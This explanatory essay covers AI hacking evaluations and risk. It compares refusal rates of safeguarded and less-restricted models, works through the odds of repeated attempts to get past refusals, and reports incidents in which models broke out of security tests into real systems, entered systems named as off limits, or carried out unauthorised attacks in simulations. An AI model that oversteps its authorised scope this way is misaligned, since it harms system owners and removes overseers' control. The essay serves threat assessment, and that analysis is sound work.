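Hacking tests usually measure what a model can do without the safeguards placed on its public version. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved security professionals, answered 95% of requests for advanced hacking help, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%. That difference is much larger than any between leading models on a saturated benchmark.

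Safeguards can even make a stronger model less dangerous than a weaker one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If a misuser gets one try, and a model that agrees to help then succeeds as often as it did on FrontierCyber, the misuser would succeed about 3% of the time with GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model, and 6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the misuser could make ten independent attempts to get past the refusals, the chance of success would be 22% with GPT-6 Astra and 15% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts, so which model is safer depends on how quickly OpenAI cuts off people who keep trying.

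Some incidents happen without anyone misusing a model. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. The models' access to a route out of the test, and their use of it, mattered more than the last few points on a benchmark, which such basic methods don't require.

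AISI recorded 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of a test that began in July. The instructions had named several systems as off limits. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the events, and models from another company for the rest. These counts can't establish which company's models behave worse, since they depend on how many runs each model made, but they show that evaluators need to measure conduct separately from skill. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It was both more capable than those models and less inclined to stay within its instructions, which is worse than either change alone.

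In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to a higher score.

Criminals have mostly not needed the best models. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers combined existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the NCSC believes ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the incidents.

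Price helps explain this. On one of AISI's ranges, a test of a given length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model. An attacker targeting thousands of poorly protected companies may do better with the cheaper model, even if it fails more often.

### Do the tests overstate or understate the danger?

The tests may overstate the danger because the ranges lack the staff who respond to alarms at real companies, and the attacks that the NCSC has seen were noisy and easy to detect. GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at evasion, so it might not repeat its perfect record on Zero Energy against an alert defender. Visible harm has also lagged behind test results. By September, software makers were releasing record numbers of fixes, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

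That last argument is less convincing now, since the NCSC reported its marked rise only two months later. An absence of incidents is also weak evidence about a model that few people can use freely. If attackers don't have access to Mythos Preview, or can't get past the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, we can learn little from the number of attacks about what either model could do for them.

The opposite argument is that testers see only part of what a model can do. AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz reports that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker. It has also underestimated how fast models improve. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had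 cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then beat the revised trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different situations. The test results probably overstate the danger for a well-run company facing today's public models. They are more likely to understate it for a company with neglected systems, or for anyone facing a skilled group that has a model without safeguards. The NCSC's response to Zero Energy, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), treats the result as changing the risks for every organisation, including those that no leading model will ever attack.

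Capabilities spread from closed models to open ones. The Decoder reports that open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. If that lag holds for harder targets, by mid-2027 people will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra and remove its safeguards. A difference of a few points between today's leading models would change that date by weeks at most.
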